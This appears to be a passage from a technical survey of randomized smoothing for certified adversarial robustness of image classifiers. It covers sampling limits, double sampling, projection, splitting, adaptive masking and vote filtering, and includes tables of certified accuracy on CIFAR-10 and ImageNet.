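Linyi Li and colleagues tested concentration on an ImageNet classifier that Salman and colleagues had trained with σ = 0.5. Of the 100 test images they selected, the classifier labelled 89 correctly without noise. Around each of these 89, they drew 1,000 random perturbations at every length from zero upwards in steps of 10. For the vast majority of images, the classifier was almost always right up to some length and almost never beyond it. For many images, a ball with this length as its radius contained a substantial share of the noise.

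The result supports an approximate version of the condition, but the theorem requires the exact one, which real networks almost certainly violate. At σ = 0.5 the ball has a radius of about 194. Two photographs whose colour values differ by a root mean square of 0.35 are 136 apart, so the ball around a picture of a panda contains many pictures of bears and cars. A network that recognizes those pictures and slightly altered versions of them returns other classes on small regions inside the ball. These regions can be so improbable under random noise that nobody would find them by sampling, and they may then reduce the certified radius very little, but a certificate requires a proof of how small they are.

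In practice, the growth with √d breaks down because the votes come from a finite sample. Suppose that 100,000 noisy copies all receive the label A. The true share could still be as low as 99.993%. A classifier that returns B only for copies more than 4.8σ away from x along the direction of the attack is therefore consistent with the votes, since with the noise used on ImageNet this region contains about 0.007% of the copies, and an even smaller share of the shorter ones. If the adversary shifts x by 4.8σ, the centre of the noise lies on the boundary, and B gets half of the votes. Hence no certificate from 100,000 samples can exceed about 4.8σ, whatever the dimension, whereas the theorem guarantees 7.8σ for a photograph.

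Taking more samples improves the certificate only slowly. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 on a photograph takes an L2 radius of 12.2, and by the same argument, this requires more than ten trillion unanimous votes at σ = 1.00. Linyi Li and colleagues found in their simulations that sampling error quickly suppressed the growth of the certified radius with dimension.

### Results of double sampling

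Linyi Li and colleagues split 100,000 samples equally between the two distributions and used 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, the second distribution was a narrower version of the smoothing noise, because concentration was weaker there. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for networks trained with the consistency penalty of Jeong and Shin. The usual and double-sampling certificates apply to the same smoothed classifiers.

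| L2 radius | CIFAR-10, usual | CIFAR-10, double | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.9 | 52.5 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
| 1.0 | 32.3 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 39.3 |
| 2.0 | 13.8 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 22.6 |
| 3.0 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

The extra calculation took 3 to 11 seconds per image, compared with about 200 seconds for sampling on ImageNet, so anyone who already uses this noise can get the gain with little extra computation. But Gaussian smoothing with strong training and the usual certificate did as well or slightly better, as Linyi Li and colleagues acknowledge. SmoothAdv, for example, had already certified 28% of ImageNet images at radius 2.0.

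Training may explain part of the shortfall. Double sampling roughly doubled the certified radii for a network trained with Gaussian noise and smoothed with the new noise. Training with the new noise improved the results overall but made the correct regions less ball-shaped, so the second measurement added less. No existing training method is designed to produce concentration, and one that was might increase the gain, within the limit set by the number of samples.

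All of these results are for the L2 norm. The largest radius in their ImageNet table, 3.0, converts to an L-infinity radius of 2/255.

### Mapping the decision region with many noises

Ettedgui and colleagues ask how much any number of such measurements could recover. Their framework keeps the smoothing noise fixed and adds distributions at certification time. If the probabilities are exact, an additional measurement never reduces the certified radius, because it can only shrink the set of classifiers the certificate has to cover.

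They prove that enough measurements bring the certificate as close as desired to the perfect one, which uses full knowledge of f. The proof divides the space into a grid of small cubes and draws uniform noise from each cube in turn. If f returns A on all the noise in a cube, the cube belongs to A's region. Cubes that contain a boundary count as belonging to another class, and a finer grid reduces the resulting loss. Unlike the result on derivatives, this result holds for smoothing noise of any shape, because the proof reconstructs the base classifier.

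The number of cubes grows exponentially with d, so the theorem shows that the information exists without giving an affordable way to collect it.

Prior knowledge about f can greatly reduce the number of noise distributions needed. If A's region is a cone with its tip at x, two uniform distributions on balls of different sizes are enough to determine the cone's angle and therefore the perfect certificate. Ettedgui and colleagues hope for a similar shortcut for ReLU networks, whose decision boundaries consist of flat pieces. However, a ReLU network can have an enormous number of these pieces, and nobody knows in advance that they form a cone.

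They also simplify some of the calculations. With n uniform distributions, the worst classifier is one of at most 2^n candidates, and with Gaussian distributions, the necessary integrals reduce from d dimensions to two. Finding the worst classifier is still a hard optimization problem, and they did not build a working certificate.

A certified radius cannot exceed the true robust radius of the smoothed classifier, however much information the certificate uses. The attack by Cohen and colleagues succeeded within twice the certified L2 radius on 53% of ImageNet images, so more information could not more than double the certified radius for those images. A perfect L-infinity certificate might gain more, because a successful L2 attack need not point towards a corner of the L-infinity cube.

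### Projecting the image

If f can see only part of the input, it seems natural to count only that part in the factor √d.

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi proposed projected randomized smoothing in 2023. The projection keeps the component of an image that lies in a chosen subspace, such as one fitted to typical photographs, and removes the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, point out that a fixed projection applied after the noise can be treated as part of the classifier, so the usual certificate applies without a new proof. If P is the projection, a perturbation δ cannot change the prediction as long as the L2 norm of Pδ is below the certified radius R. This includes perturbations of any size that the projection removes entirely, so the certified region has a far larger volume than a ball of radius R.

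The L-infinity radius need not grow at all. If the adversary can change each value by up to r, the largest possible L2 norm of Pδ is r times the largest L1 norm of any L2 unit vector in the subspace. The unit vector that brightens every value equally has an L1 norm of √d, so a subspace that contains it gives exactly the old radius, R/√d, even if the subspace has only one dimension. A subspace fitted to photographs will almost certainly include overall brightness, since photographs vary so much in it.

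A random direction is hardly better, with an L1 norm of about 0.8√d. The projection therefore has to make f depend on only a few pixels, not just a few dimensions, as in the earlier example of a small image with a black border. The information in a photograph is spread over the whole picture, so a fixed choice of a few pixels would usually discard much of the information needed to classify the image.

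### Splitting the image

Xia and colleagues (2024) instead split the image into two smaller ones, each containing some of the pixels. They then take a vote over a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of each smaller image.

A two-class calculation shows what splitting can gain. Suppose the prediction is the class with the higher average share of votes over the two halves, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of A. If the adversary shifts the halves by L2 distances a and b, class A keeps an average above one half as long as

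a + b < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For a total L2 length r, the sum a + b is largest when the adversary divides the shift equally, which gives a + b = √2 · r. The certified radius is therefore

R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both halves were as easy to classify under noise as the whole image, the radius would be √2 times as large. But each half has only half as many values to average the noise over. For a linear classifier whose evidence is spread evenly over the pixels, this reduces Φ⁻¹ of the probability by a factor of exactly √2, which cancels the gain. Splitting helps only to the extent that a real network loses less than this. Since both halves grow with the image, the L-infinity radius still contains the full factor √d.

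### Choosing the pixels after a first look

A mask that depends on the image can keep the few pixels that matter. But an adversary may manipulate the choice of mask, just as it may manipulate a noise level that depends on the input. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, which Lyu and others presented at NeurIPS 2024, certifies the choice of mask and the classification together.

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the whole image, and let a network choose a mask from the result.
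2. Apply the mask to the original image, add fresh noise with standard deviation σ₂, and classify with the help of both noisy versions.

The proof rests on the fact that Gaussian guarantees combine even when the second step depends on the outcome of the first. If the mask keeps k values and the adversary changes each value by at most r, the two steps together reveal no more about the attack than a single Gaussian shift of

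r · √(d/σ₁² + k/σ₂²)

standard deviations. Class A keeps its majority as long as this is below Φ⁻¹(p_A). In ordinary smoothing, the corresponding shift is r√d/σ.

A mask that keeps 1% of a 224 × 224 photograph leaves 1,505 values, roughly a patch of 22 × 22 pixels. If each step gets half of the budget, σ₁ is 1.41σ and σ₂ is 0.14σ. Ordinary smoothing needs σ of at least 3.2 to certify 8/255 with 100,000 samples. With the same σ split over two steps, the first network would have to select the right 1% of the picture under noise of σ₁ = 4.5, and the classifier would then receive that part with noise of σ₂ = 0.45.

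The factor √d therefore remains in the first step, but locating an object is easier than classifying it and may need only a low-resolution image. Averaging 7 × 7 blocks of pixels with noise σ₁ = 4.5 gives a 32 × 32 thumbnail with noise σ = 0.64. This is most likely to be enough for a small object against a plain background, and least likely when the class depends on the whole scene.

### Discarding noisy copies

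Some systems discard noisy copies that look uninformative, for example because f is unsure about them, and count votes only from the rest. This raises the winner's share, so the usual formula appears to give a larger radius. Khilji and colleagues show that the formula can fail when copies are discarded this way.

Suppose a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies, and A gets 90% of the remaining votes. The radius proof applies to the probability that a copy both passes the filter and receives the label A, which is only 0.09 here. It does not apply to the 90%, for which the usual formula would give a radius of 1.28σ, because the denominator of that ratio, the share of copies that pass the filter, can change when the adversary shifts the image.

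The remedy is to use these joint probabilities. If s_A and s_B are the shares of all noisy copies that pass the filter and receive A or B, then

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B))

is a valid radius for the filtered classifier. It needs no additional runs of the network. In the example, with s_A = 0.09 and s_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.49σ. Khilji and colleagues prove that no larger radius follows from the two joint probabilities. They also prove that shares among the surviving votes guarantee no positive radius at all if the filter may be arbitrary.

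The usual formula remains valid if the set of copies that pass the filter is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The range of valid pixel values is convex, so one can draw noise on the condition that every value stays between 0 and 1 and keep the ordinary certificate. For a mid-grey value and σ = 0.5, this nearly halves the standard deviation of the noise. But it also makes the image fainter, because a change in the original value moves the average noisy value by only 29% as much. The signal-to-noise ratio falls, so the noise is no easier for a classifier, even though it looks milder.

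Even if a filter is not convex, the older certificate based on the Rényi divergence applies to the surviving votes as long as the variance of the surviving copies is at most σ² in every direction, wherever the adversary moves the image. Khilji and colleagues built such a filter for CIFAR-10 classifiers at σ = 0.25, which keeps copies in either of two parallel bands. They tested it on the 2,000 images of CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for the same classes.

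| Certificate | Images certified at L2 radius 0.2 | At radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, joint probabilities | 725 | 0 |
| Filter, variance bound | 892 | 381 |
| No filter, usual certificate | 948 | 529 |

The variance bound recovers much of what the joint probabilities lose, but smoothing without a filter certifies more images at both radii.

Khilji and colleagues also examined AuditVotes, which keeps only the noisy copies on which the network's confidence exceeds 0.9. Calculating certified accuracy from the shares of surviving votes gives 60.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. The valid certificate gives 32.0%, and smoothing without the filter gives 39.2%. Among 128 images chosen before they ran the network, they found 12 for which the filtered classifier's prediction changed within the radius that the invalid calculation had certified. When they tried nine confidence thresholds on development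 images, not filtering worked best.

### Restricting the adversary to valid images

Khilji and colleagues distinguish filtering from methods that use the known range of the inputs, such as those of Kou and others (2022) and Voráček and Hein (2023). The adversary's image must also have values between 0 and 1, so some perturbations in the L-infinity ball are impossible, such as making a black value darker.

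This restriction does not change the factor √d. Every value can still move by 8/255 in at least one direction, because no value is close to both 0 and 1. The adversary can therefore always find a valid image at the full L2 distance of 8/255 · √d from the original, or 12.2 for a photograph. The restriction could matter if it excluded the directions in which a classifier is weak, but a certificate based only on p_A contains no information about those directions.
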